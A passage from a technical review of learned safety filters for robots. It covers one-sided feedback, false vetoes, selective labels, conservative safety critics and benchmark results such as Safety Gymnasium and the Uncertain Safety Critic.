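- False vetoes continue until a random trial reveals them. Each correction takes √(T/M₋) false vetoes on average, and the original algorithm needs at most M₋ corrections, so these mistakes add up to at most √(T × M₋).
- Random trials sometimes execute real hazards. There are at most T refusals, and each leads to a trial with probability √(M₋/T), so this also adds at most √(T × M₋).

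Suppose M₊ is 5, M₋ is 4 and the robot makes 10,000 decisions. With full feedback, the original algorithm makes at most nine mistakes. With one-sided feedback, the converted algorithm tries 2% of the actions it would otherwise refuse, and the bound is 5 + 2√40,000 = 405 mistakes. Over a million decisions, it tries 0.2% of such actions and the bound is 4,005 mistakes, so the maximum error rate falls from about 4% to 0.4%. If the algorithm never tried these actions, it could repeat a single false veto on nearly every decision.

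This bound assumes that at least one rule the learner considers classifies every action correctly. Chance then plays no part in the outcomes, unlike in the corridor, where a trip within the risk limit can still end in a fall. For noisy outcomes, Raman and colleagues prove that the learner needs to make at most about 3√(L × T × ln T) more mistakes than the best available rule. L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can be forced to make with full feedback and no noise.

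### How fast mistakes accumulate

Raman and colleagues show that, without noise, the best achievable number of mistakes grows in one of three ways, depending on the set of rules that might be true.

- **Constant.** If there are only 20 possible rules, the learner can accept every action that at least one remaining rule classifies as safe. It never makes a false veto, and each false pass eliminates at least one rule, so it makes at most 19 mistakes however long it runs.
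- **Proportional to √T.** Suppose that exactly one of endlessly many kinds of action is safe. A refusal reveals nothing, and a trial will probably hit a hazard. Four times as many decisions lead to about twice as many mistakes.
- **Proportional to T.** Suppose that turning is safe up to some unknown speed, and that an opponent always proposes a speed halfway between the fastest safe speed and the slowest unsafe speed so far. Earlier outcomes don't help with the next proposal, so the learner can be wrong about half the time.

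With full feedback, growth can only be constant or proportional to T. Growth proportional to √T arises with one-sided feedback because the learner can find out about actions it would refuse only by trying some of them, which risks mistakes.

Random trials are awkward for a robot's operators because nobody can predict when the robot will attempt an action its filter classifies as dangerous. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) presents the first widely applicable method that doesn't use randomness. The method still tries refused actions, but past decisions determine when. In a simple version for certain sets of rules, the learner keeps a count for each remaining rule of how often it has refused an action that the rule classifies as safe. When a rule's count reaches √T, the learner accepts the next action that the rule classifies as safe.

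Chase and Mehalel's general method combines these counts across many rules, and its number of mistakes grows at most as √(L × T × log T). With random trials, the rate falls to √(L × T), which no deterministic method can match for some sets of rules. Noise makes the difference much larger. If the best rule is wrong on 1,000 of a million decisions, the bound is on the order of 32,000 mistakes for deterministic methods and 2,000 for randomised ones, ignoring constants and logarithms.

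In all these results, an opponent chooses which action the learner judges next. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) instead gives the learner a list of n cases and lets it choose the order. As n increases, the best achievable number of mistakes then either stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n.

Choosing the order of tests helps greatly in the speed example. The learner can start with the slowest speed and work upwards. It makes one mistake, at the first unsafe speed, and then correctly refuses everything faster. Engineers can choose this order before they deploy a robot, but during deliveries the building and the delivery requests largely determine which situations come up.

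### When a crash costs more than a detour

These bounds count a crash and an unnecessary detour as one mistake each. In the example with 10,000 decisions, up to 200 of the mistakes could be crashes during deliberate trials. Few operators would accept that many crashes to avoid a few hundred detours.

If a crash counts C times as much as a false veto, the same proof shows that the trial probability that minimises the bound on the weighted total is √(M₋/(C × T)). With C = 100, the robot tries 0.2% of refused actions instead of 2%. The limit on expected crashes during trials falls from 200 to 20, but the limit on false vetoes rises from about 200 to about 2,000. False vetoes therefore last longer when crashes are given more weight. If the operators can't accept any risk of a crash, the robot makes no trials, and random exploration can't correct its false vetoes.

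*Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) includes unequal losses from the start. In its framework, a 10% risk limit is right if the loss from a crash is nine times the loss from a false veto. If a false veto has a loss of 1, an action with a 10% risk has an expected loss of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 when executed and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 when refused.

A learner that uses Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the possible risks, draws one set of risks from it at random, and acts as if that set were correct. Suppose that a robot is barred from a corridor when the estimated risk of falling is 10% or more, that it has fallen once in ten trips, and that all levels of risk seemed equally likely beforehand. The true risk then has a 30% probability of being below 10%, so the robot enters the corridor on 30% of occasions. After three falls in ten trips, it would enter on 2%. The learner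 therefore retries an action more often when its veto is more doubtful, unlike Helmbold's method, which tries every refused action equally often.

Grant and Leslie prove that, on average, the extra loss compared with a learner that knows the true risks grows at most as √(d × T × log T), where d is the number of features that describe an action. They assume that these features determine the risk through a logistic regression model. Their bound limits the total extra loss but not the risk of any one trial. After one fall in ten trips, the average of the plausible risks is 17%, so the robot estimates that the risk of every trial exceeds the 10% limit.

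### The hot stove effect

People's judgments can go wrong in the same way. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which once sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided even cold ones. People and organisations that repeat what worked and avoid what didn't become biased against options that at first seemed worse than they were, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. Learning more slowly reduces this bias, but also makes people persist longer with options that really are bad, just as the 50-trip rule keeps the robot in dangerous corridors.

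Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if poor early results merely reduce the number of later trials rather than end them. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The expected average of all the payoffs is then −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

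The cause is the weight of the first two payoffs in the final average. If they average +1, the learner draws ten more times, which reduces the expected final average to 1/6. If they average −1, it draws only once more, which leaves the expected final average at −2/3. Although the learner averages everything it has observed, it corrects early bad luck less than early good luck.

Suppose the delivery robot has a true 2% risk of falling on each trip through a corridor. After ten trips, it makes 90 more if it hasn't fallen and only ten more if it has. Its final observed fall rate averages 1.8% in the first case and 6.5% in the second, and the overall average is 2.7%. A filter that still allows occasional trips therefore also overestimates the risk on average, though the bias shrinks as the number of trips grows.

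### Selective labels

Researchers who study decisions about people call missing outcomes of this kind the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers have long known a closely related problem as verification bias. It arises when doctors order a definitive test for only some patients, so the records don't show which of the others had the disease.

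Missing outcomes distort evaluation as well as training. An engineer who checks the robot's critic against its logged trips can test it only on trips that passed the filter. The critic could be perfectly calibrated on those trips and still veto hundreds of safe actions.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often don't solve the problem of missing outcomes. One correction gives more weight to outcomes that were unlikely to be observed. If the filter allows a kind of action one time in 50, each observed outcome counts 50 times. But if the filter always refuses the action, there is no outcome to weight.

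De-Arteaga and colleagues use cases where experts consistently reach the same decision. This could help a robot if several people independently judged a refused action to be safe. But if the filter itself were treated as the expert, its consistent vetoes would count as evidence that it was right.

Another approach fills in the missing outcomes with predictions extrapolated from the accepted cases. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that this needs further assumptions. At the junction, the operators could fill in the missing corridor trips with the critic's own estimate of 14%, but retraining on those invented trips would only reproduce that estimate.

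### What a neural network infers about refused actions

The counting rule keeps a separate record for each corridor, so it can't learn anything about a closed one. A neural network uses the same parameters for every corridor, so data from one corridor can change its estimates for others. These changes can remove a false veto or spread it to other corridors.

As a rough stand-in for a network, suppose the estimate for a corridor counts trips through that corridor fully and trips through similar corridors at half weight. The robot has fallen once in seven trips through corridor A, a rate of 14%, which triggers a veto. In similar corridors, it has fallen once in 50 trips. The combined estimate for corridor A is (1 + 0.5)/(7 + 25), or 4.7%, so the veto ends without another trip through A.

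Suppose that the robot has fallen four times in 20 trips through a wet corridor and then starts using a dry one that looks similar. After five trips without a fall, the estimated risk for the dry corridor is (0 + 2)/(5 + 10), or 13%. The filter blocks the dry corridor even though the robot has never fallen there, so the robot can't make more trips that could show that the two corridors differ.

Bootstrapping can also correct a false veto. If the robot enters part of a closed corridor through a side door and crosses it safely, the critic's risk estimate for that part falls. Retraining on old records of the robot using the main entrance then lowers the estimate for that entrance too. This works only if the old records are still available and the robot has another way in.

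Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, studied neural networks under one-sided feedback, where a bank learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan. A network trained on those outcomes can keep rejecting good customers because it never receives the data that would correct it. But wrongly granted loans lead to defaults, and training on those defaults corrects the network.

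The PLOT method takes a random share of the applicants that the network would reject, adds them to the training data with an invented label of "repaid", and trains a copy of the network on that data. If the copy predicts that an applicant will repay, the bank grants the loan and learns the true outcome. As real outcomes accumulate, the invented labels have less and less influence.

In the corridor, the same idea would mean adding one imaginary safe trip to the record. If the robot had fallen once in ten trips, its estimated risk would drop to one in 11, or 9.1%, and it would make a trial. If it had fallen once in seven, the estimate would drop only to one in eight, or 12.5%, and the veto would stand. Trials therefore happen only where a little favourable evidence could change the decision.

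Pacchiano and colleagues tested PLOT on three standard datasets, where the tasks were to identify people with high incomes, customers who would respond to a bank's marketing, and images of the digit 5. Each method made decisions in batches of 32 over 2,000 rounds. The researchers measured how much less reward each method earned than a network trained on the full dataset, averaging over five runs.

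PLOT was competitive on all three datasets and did best on the images. Its results varied much less between runs than those of a greedy network, which accepts whatever it predicts to be good. Among the cases the current network would have rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one.

Greedy runs may have varied so much because some got stuck in false rejections and others didn't. But the reward measure combines both kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show how long false rejections lasted. There is also evidence that greedy learning can be good enough. Pacchiano and colleagues cite a 2007 spam-filtering study by Sculley in which a simple greedy strategy worked better than Helmbold's method. Random trials can do more harm than the errors they correct, especially if data from similar cases already correct most of those errors.

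These experiments are only an indirect guide to robots, because a veto changes the robot's next state, while a loan decision doesn't change which customer comes next. PLOT also accepts every case in its first round, which could be disastrous on a physical machine. None of the robot experiments described so far tracked individual false vetoes through repeated rounds of retraining. False vetoes can clearly persist under one-sided feedback, but there is little evidence of how often they do in practice.

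### How successful avoidance removes failures from the data

One-sided feedback can also lead to false passes. As the agent gets better at avoiding failure, failures become rare in its recent data, and the critic may gradually lose what it learned from them. Suppose the robot's trips last 50 steps and it falls on one trip in ten early in training. One record in 500 then shows a fall, so about 40% of random training batches of 256 records contain at least one. If the robot later falls on only one trip in 1,000, about 0.5% of batches drawn from recent data contain a fall.

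A neural network trained almost entirely on new data can lose its accuracy on old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe the resulting cycle, the Sisyphean curse of the title. The agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, gradually forgets the lesson as training continues, and has to experience the catastrophe again.

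The problem appeared in a simple game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player moves left or right on a hill. The player earns more reward higher up, but falls off if it goes past the top. A DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to predict future reward, quickly learned to stay on the hill. With further training, it ended up always moving towards the top and periodically fell off. The DQN also kept failing at a constant rate in CartPole, the pole-balancing task.

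The proposed remedy is a separate network, the fear model, that predicts whether a catastrophe is likely within a set number of steps. The algorithm stores states that came shortly before a catastrophe in one dataset and safe states in another, and trains the fear model on batches drawn equally from both. It then subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted danger from the DQN's training target. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest, these agents earned more reward than the ordinary DQN, with fewer catastrophes in Asteroids and a similar rate in Seaquest.

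Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Lipton and colleagues trained the DQN more often on recorded catastrophes, which should have helped if losing those records were the only problem, but it did no better. They suggest that the agent also needs a warning in the states leading up to a catastrophe, which the fear model provides.

A learned veto depends on the same kind of data as the fear model, although the fear model doesn't veto actions. If a filter keeps a robot away from a staircase for months, recent records contain no falls there. The critic's risk score for driving over the edge can then drift below the veto threshold, and the system may get no new evidence of the danger until the robot falls.

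Ju and colleagues also keep safe and unsafe examples apart when training their four-legged robot's critic, and they include a fixed share of each in every training batch. They expect this to preserve rare failures, reduce missed hazards and help keep the critic calibrated. They don't compare it with using a single mixed dataset in their main experiments, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In Recovery RL, the recorded violations used for pretraining can serve a similar purpose.

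Fixed shares, which are meant to prevent false passes, can also distort the risk scale. Suppose that 1% of the robot's actions lead to failure but half of the training examples do. A critic fitted to those examples multiplies the odds of failure by 99, so it gives an action with a 2% risk a score of 67%. The operators would have to convert the scores back or choose a new threshold to avoid many false vetoes.

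A permanent record of failures also preserves the misleading falls from reckless early training described earlier. Safe trips by the current policy could outweigh them, but the filter prevents those trips. Engineers therefore need to record which policy was in control during each failure and the conditions at the time.

### Getting evidence about refused actions

Random trials need the fewest assumptions about how risks are related, but someone has to accept the harm they may cause. Suppose the critic's estimate of 14% for the dry corridor comes from one fall in seven trips. Four more trips without a fall would bring the rate down to one in 11, just below the limit. If the corridor's true risk is 2%, the robot has a 92% chance of making those four trips without falling. If it tries 2% of refused actions, it will need an average of 200 refusals to complete four trials. The operators could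 reduce the harm from a fall by sending the robot without a parcel, although an empty robot may balance differently from a loaded one.

Sampling near the threshold tests actions where a small error changes the decision. SQRL's pre-training samples near the threshold but only below it, so it can reveal unsafe actions that the critic allows but never tests an action that the critic refuses. Also trying actions slightly above the threshold could reveal that an action scored at 11% should be scored at 9% and allowed. It would not uncover a safe action that the critic scores at 60%, so sampling near the threshold works best if the critic's errors are small.

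A third option is to expand a set of actions already known to be safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, SafeOpt, in 2015. It repeats four steps:

1. Start with at least one setting known to be safe.
2. Use the measurements so far to calculate a cautious estimate of safety at each setting in the safe set.
3. Add untested settings that are close enough to remain safe, given a limit on how fast safety can change between settings.
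4. Test an uncertain setting in the safe set that could enlarge the set or improve performance.

Suppose the robot turns a corner at 0.5 m/s and stays 30 cm from the wall. If each extra 0.1 m/s reduces this distance by at most 10 cm, every speed below 0.8 m/s is safe. The robot then tries 0.7 m/s and measures a distance of 20 cm, so it can extend the safe range to just below 0.9 m/s. In this way, it learns about faster turns without deliberately trying one that might hit the wall.

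SafeOpt guarantees with high probability that no test violates the safety limit, provided its statistical model and its bound on the rate of change are correct. If a small increase in speed makes the wheels lose their grip, the bound is wrong and a test can end in a crash. The method also needs a graded measurement such as distance, because a record of "no fall" doesn't show how close the robot came to falling. It can't reach a safe action if every path to it leads through unsafe ones. The choice between the corridor and the detour has no intermediate settings, unless the robot can enter the corridor for a metre or two and come back.

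Simulation can supply outcomes for refused actions without physical harm. The maze labels that Mootz and colleagues used came from simulation, so they covered both refused and accepted actions. For a real robot, simulated labels are only as accurate as the simulator. If it gives every floor the same grip, the labels will show the wet corridor to be as safe as the dry one.

A simulator would also allow a direct test of how long false vetoes last. Researchers could train two critics over many rounds, one only on the outcomes of accepted actions and the other also on simulated outcomes of refused actions. If the first critic's share of false vetoes grew while the second critic corrected its own, one-sided feedback would be the likely cause. Both critics would need the same number of training examples, since extra data alone could improve the second critic's estimates.

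## Deliberately overestimating risk, and the results on safety benchmarks

A critic that overestimates risk makes fewer false passes but more false vetoes. A false pass can break the robot, while a false veto usually only delays it, so some researchers deliberately bias their critics towards caution, which they call conservatism. One such method is Conservative Safety Critics, described earlier as an example of a filter that searches for a low score.

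### How the loss raises some estimates and lowers others

Bharadhwaj and colleagues train the critic to minimise a loss with three terms:

loss = −α × (average estimate for the current policy's actions) + α × (average estimate for the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared difference between estimate and target)

Each of the three terms is an average over recorded states. The first term falls when the critic raises its estimates for actions the current policy would choose, and the second falls when it lowers its estimates for recorded actions. The weight α sets the strength of these two terms. The third term is the ordinary training loss with bootstrapped targets. Without the second term, the critic would raise its estimates even for actions with plenty of data.

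If the critic could set every estimate separately, the loss would be smallest at

Q(s, a) = target + α × (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s, and β(a|s) is that action's share of the records from that state. Suppose the delivery robot took the corridor in 20% of its recorded visits to the junction, but its policy now chooses the corridor 40% of the time. With α = 0.05, the corridor's estimate rises by 5 percentage points. The detour makes up 80% of the records and 60% of the policy's choices, so its estimate falls by 1.25 points. The average change, weighted by the policy's choices, is an increase of 1.25 points.

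The method therefore overestimates risk only on average. It raises estimates for actions the policy has started to favour and lowers them for actions the policy is abandoning. If the policy's choices match those in the records, it leaves the estimates unchanged.

This correction can strengthen a false veto, because the records contain only executed actions. If the filter keeps refusing the corridor while the policy still proposes it 40% of the time, the corridor's share of the records shrinks. Once that share falls to 2%, the formula adds 95 points to the risk estimate, although the robot has learned nothing new about the corridor.

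Real networks probably don't reach this minimum. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used α = 0.5 and found nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5. For the corridor in the first example, the formula would add 5 points at α = 0.05, 50 at 0.5 and 500 at 5, so performance should have differed much more if the networks followed it.

The threshold also matters less than it seems to. After each round of training, the method sets

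ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − failure rate in the previous round)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode. With the paper's γ of 0.99 and a χ of 3%, the threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures. If more than 3% of episodes end in failure, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. But the filter executes the lowest-scoring of its 100 candidates whether or not any of them passes, so the threshold doesn't change which action the robot takes. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it either. In this filter, conservatism affects a decision only if it changes the order of the candidates.

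### A bound on the probability of failure

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure per episode after a policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The bound depends on the advantage of an action, which here means its risk minus the average risk of the policy's actions in the same state. The symbols are:

- χ, the permitted probability of failure.
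- ζ, the sampling error in the previous policy's observed failure rate, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.
- Δ, the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantage.
- γ, the discount factor.
- δ, the most that one update may change the policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities.
- ε_C, the size of the new policy's average advantage in the state where it is largest.

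A positive Δ lowers the bound, which is the formal argument for conservatism. But Δ measures errors in the advantage, so overestimating the risk of every action by the same amount, say 10 points, leaves all the advantages unchanged and doesn't improve the bound.

As with bootstrapping, dividing by 1 − γ magnifies small errors, by a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99. If the critic underestimates the advantage by only 0.002, Δ is −0.002 and the third term adds 0.2 to the bound. With a permitted risk of 3%, the bound is then at least 23%.

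The last term grows even faster, because it divides by (1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01, as in the paper's experiments, and ε_C = 0.01, it is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 ≈ 14

A probability can't exceed 1, so a bound of 14 is uninformative. An average overestimate of 0.14 would cancel this term. Without that overestimate, reducing the term to 0.01 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is two million times smaller than the paper's setting and would make learning extremely slow. With γ = 0.9 the term would be only 0.13, but the critic would then give a score below 10% to a failure that is certain to happen 22 steps later.

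Nobody can calculate ε_C before the update, so the paper also gives a condition that uses the largest possible value of ε_C, 2. Δ must then exceed about 28 to guarantee that the failure probability stays below χ. This is impossible at the paper's settings because the critic's estimates can't exceed 1, so Δ can't exceed 2. A further theorem states that total failures grow only with the square root of the number of samples if χ shrinks over time. Its proof drops the last two terms of the bound, a step that is valid only if the overestimate is large enough to cancel the final term.

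The formula still shows which changes help, such as making smaller policy updates and raising the risk estimates for actions the policy is moving towards, but only experiments can show whether the method works.

### Failures at a limit of zero

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with four training runs each. In two tasks, an agent had to cross a maze with traps, and it failed after spending 25 time steps in the traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or moving it out of a marked area. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling.

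The method led to up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or higher rewards. One alternative was a safety critic that used an ensemble of 20 networks instead of the conservative loss. It eventually came close to zero failures, but the conservative critic reached that level much earlier in training.

Tightening the limit reduced failures and slowed learning. Even with the limit χ set to zero, the agent still failed quite a few times, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. Some failures are unavoidable in this set-up, because the critic learns about danger only from failures. In the car maze, starting with 1,000 records labelled by hand as safe or unsafe reduced failures considerably.

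As in Oh and colleagues' experiments, the failure counts don't show false vetoes, but the similar final rewards suggest that false vetoes had little lasting effect on performance.

### Flattened cost gradients

Training a policy against a critic depends on the critic's gradient as well as on correct vetoes. The gradient is how steeply the estimate changes as the action changes, and training uses it to adjust each action in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. Suppose the delivery robot passes an open stairwell, and compare two critics that both overestimate the risk.

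| Distance from the stairwell | True risk | Critic that adds 10 points | Critic that inflates risk unevenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 30% | 40% | 95% |
| 40 cm | 10% | 20% | 93% |
| 60 cm | 2% | 12% | 92% |

With a limit of 10%, both critics veto all three distances, although the true risk at two of them is within the limit. But moving from 20 cm to 60 cm lowers the first critic's estimate by 28 points, as much as the true risk falls, so the policy can still learn to keep its distance. The same move lowers the second critic's estimate by only 3 points, which gives the policy little signal for learning to move away.

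Inflated estimates can also create slopes where the true risk is flat. In a safe area, such a slope pulls the policy away from actions that earn more reward. A penalty weight on predicted cost magnifies these misleading slopes too, especially after the agent has exceeded its cost limit.

### What Safety Gymnasium measures

Researchers often compare safety critics on Safety Gymnasium, the collection of simulated tasks that Oh and colleagues used to test their filters. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the tasks and compares 16 algorithms. In Goal tasks, a robot drives to a series of target positions. In Button tasks it touches the highlighted button, and in Push tasks it moves a box to a target. Velocity tasks reward running but set a speed limit.

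The robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard area, hits a pillar, or touches or moves a fragile vase. The *Safety Gymnasium* project page also describes moving objects called gremlins in the Button tasks. Ji and colleagues set the limit on total cost per episode at 25, so the robot can pass through hazards and still stay within the limit.

Ji and colleagues divide each agent's reward by that of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, and divide its cost by the budget, so a cost of 1 in the table is exactly on budget. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPPO-PID penalise cost with an adjustable weight.

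| Task | Algorithm | Reward relative to PPO | Cost relative to budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot with a speed limit | CPPO-PID | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Ant robot pushing a box | TRPO-Lag | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Car pressing buttons (CarButton1) | PPO-Lag | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Four-legged robot driving to goals (DoggoGoal1) | CPPO-PID | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first and last rows are equally good on cost, but the humanoid runs well within its speed limit, while the four-legged robot achieves nothing. On CarButton1, PPO's cost was 16 times the budget, and PPO-Lag stayed within the budget but earned almost no task reward.

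These algorithms don't veto actions, so false vetoes can't explain the low rewards. But a filter that blocked every useful move could produce the same scores. A false veto adds nothing to the cost if the fallback is harmless, and it can lower the cost by keeping the robot away from all hazards. It also lowers the reward, but so can correct vetoes, a poor fallback, or a policy that hasn't learned the task.

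Scores can also depend on the implementation. On CarButton1, Ji and colleagues' version of the FOCOPS algorithm earned 0.04 of PPO's reward at 1.2 times the budget, while the original version earned 0.53 at 6 times the budget. A difference in scores between two published methods may therefore come partly from their implementations.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, try to keep the benefits of conservatism without the flattened gradients. Their Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates the overestimation on actions that are both poorly understood and costly. For each record in a training batch, it calculates an uncertainty score:

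u = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + dI)⁻¹ g

The vector g lists how much the critic's estimate for that record would change with each of the network's parameters. The sum combines this information for all records in the batch, I is the identity matrix, and d is a small constant that makes the inverse possible. If many records depend on the same parameters, the sum is large and u is small. With a single parameter and n identical records, u is about 1/n.

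The conservative part of the loss is weighted by log(1 + u), doubled if the record's predicted cost is above the batch average. It compares the recorded action with alternatives drawn evenly from all possible actions. Bethell and colleagues intend it to make the critic more cautious about poorly covered actions. Minimising the printed formula appears to do the opposite, lowering the estimates for the alternatives and raising the estimate for the recorded action, so the sign may be a misprint.

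A second step, called refinement, is meant to reduce the uncertainty itself. For the most uncertain records, it trains the critic towards an average of the nearest neighbours' costs, with closer neighbours counting more. If a record has two neighbours, one with cost 0 and another twice as far away with cost 0.3, the new target is 0.1. A penalty prevents large changes in the estimates. Averaging assumes that cost varies smoothly, so it could blur a sharp boundary such as the edge of a staircase.

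The critic also filters actions. If the predicted cost is too high, the filter evaluates random variations of the action and executes the one with the lowest estimate. Choosing the lowest estimate introduces the selection bias described earlier.

Bethell and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each:

- In CarGoal1 and CarGoal2, a car had to reach a goal among 9 or 20 hazards.
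- In CarButton1 and CarButton2, it had to press the right button among hazards and wrong buttons.
- In FetchReach, a robot arm had to reach a point without moving too fast or too jerkily.
- HalfCheetah, the running robot, had a speed limit.

They compared the new critic with an ordinary safety critic, a conservative one and several other algorithms, including DDPG, which ignores cost. The cost budget was 5 on most tasks, and episodes ended when the car reached its goal or pressed the button. In Ji and colleagues' version, the budget is 25 and a new target appears after each success, so costs from the two studies aren't comparable, even on tasks with the same name.

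On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's cost map with the true one. The mean squared error of the gradients was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for the new one, which supports the claim that conservatism distorts gradients. But the conservative critic had the lowest error in the contrast between hazardous and safe areas, at 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary critic and 0.08 for the new one. A veto depends on that contrast, while policy training depends on the gradient, so a critic can be good for one and bad for the other.

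### Ten runs after training

Bethell and colleagues then ran each trained agent ten times per task. All four agents in the table reached the goal in every run on CarGoal2.

| Agent | CarGoal2: cost | CarButton1: cost | CarButton1: success | CarButton2: cost | CarButton2: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no safety critic | 41.8 | 71.4 | 90% | 31.3 | 100% |
| Ordinary critic | 31.2 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
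| Conservative critic | 27.0 | 7.9 | 70% | 14.1 | 80% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 20.3 | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 | 100% |

On CarButton2, the agent with the ordinary critic had a perfect safety score but never pressed the right button. The paper's tables don't include veto counts, so they don't show whether the filter stopped this agent or its policy had learned to stay away from the buttons. Deliberate overestimation can't have caused the failure, because the ordinary critic doesn't use it. The agent with the conservative critic succeeded in eight runs out of ten.

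On CarGoal2, the reported costs for all three critics were far above the budget of 5, though they may be in different units from the budget. The paper's appendix gives a cost of 0.2 for each contact with a hazard, so an average over ten runs could easily be 20.34. But all 27 nonzero averages for the four car tasks are multiples of 0.1, which suggests that these runs counted each contact as 1. If so, the CarGoal2 costs should be divided by five, which gives 6.2, 5.4 and 4.1, and only the new critic kept within the budget.

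The ranking of the critics is also uncertain. Costs varied so much between runs that the difference of 6.7 between the conservative and the new critic has a standard error of about 10, so chance could easily explain it. On CarGoal1, the average cost was 2.0 with the conservative critic and 0.7 with the new one. The reported averages and standard deviations are possible only if each agent had nine runs with zero cost and one bad run, with a cost of 20 for the conservative critic and 7 for the new one.

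The new critic's success rate is stronger evidence, because it was the only one of the three critics to complete the button tasks in every run. A version without refinement also did so, but with a higher safety cost, so refinement may have improved safety more than success.

### Where the 40% comes from

The paper's headline claim is that the new critic reduces safety violations by about 40%. A shorter version, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues' *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026), names the comparison, which is with DDPG on CarButton1. These are the averages during training, where the budget was 5:

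| Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no safety critic | 6.20 | 9.50 |
| Ordinary critic | 5.12 | 5.96 |
| Conservative critic | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.38 | 6.02 |

With the new critic, the cost on this task was 6.02, which is 37% lower than the 9.50 of an agent that made no attempt to be safe. Both older critics had slightly lower costs, but the new one had the highest reward of all the methods tested. All three critics exceeded the budget.

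The other headline figure is a reduction of about 83% in gradient error, from 0.58 with the ordinary critic to 0.10 with the new one. It comes from CarGoal2 alone. Compared with the conservative critic, the reduction is 95%.

### Counting vetoes, successes and violations together

A few recent studies report how often the filter intervened, along with success and safety. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tests filters that take a safety rule in plain language, such as "avoid the milk box". It compares one general filter for all rules with a separate filter for each rule. In Safe Grab, a simulated arm moves a block to a target area, and in Safe Wipe it wipes dirt off a table. For the results tabulated here, the filters received the true positions of all objects, and each result covers 50 scenes.

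| Task and filter | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, no filter | 100% | 76% | – |
| Safe Grab, separate filters | 62% | 48% | 18% |
| Safe Grab, general filter | 60% | 46% | 9% |
| Safe Wipe, no filter | 62% | 84% | – |
| Safe Wipe, separate filters | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Safe Wipe, general filter | 9% | 48% | 19% |

For Safe Wipe, success means the share of dirt removed. The intervention rate is a poor guide to success and collisions. On Safe Grab, the general filter intervened half as often as the separate filters, with almost the same success and collision rates. On Safe Wipe, the two intervened about equally often, but the general filter allowed far more collisions. The intervention rate counts correct and false vetoes alike, and a single early veto can make many later ones unnecessary.

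Tabbara and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring false vetoes. Each scene contained one forbidden object and one permitted object, and the controller steered the arm towards each in turn. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%, so the filter seems to have blocked about a quarter of the harmless approaches. With objects the filter hadn't seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so it barely distinguished between forbidden and permitted objects. In Safe Wipe, the figures were 38% and 56% with familiar objects and 56% and 70% with new ones.

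Reporting success and collision rates separately can also make it unclear whether the robot got better at completing the task safely. Without a filter, every Safe Grab run succeeded and 76% included a collision, so 24% were both successful and safe. With the general filter, 60% succeeded and 46% included a collision. The share of safe successes could therefore be from 14% to 54%, depending on how many of the successful runs included a collision.

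Newer benchmarks for vision-language-action policies avoid this problem by classifying whole episodes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts them into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. In the CarButton1 runs after training, the ordinary critic's ten runs would count as five safe successes and five safe failures. The average cost of the new critic's ten successes, 15.9, isn't enough to determine how many of them were safe.

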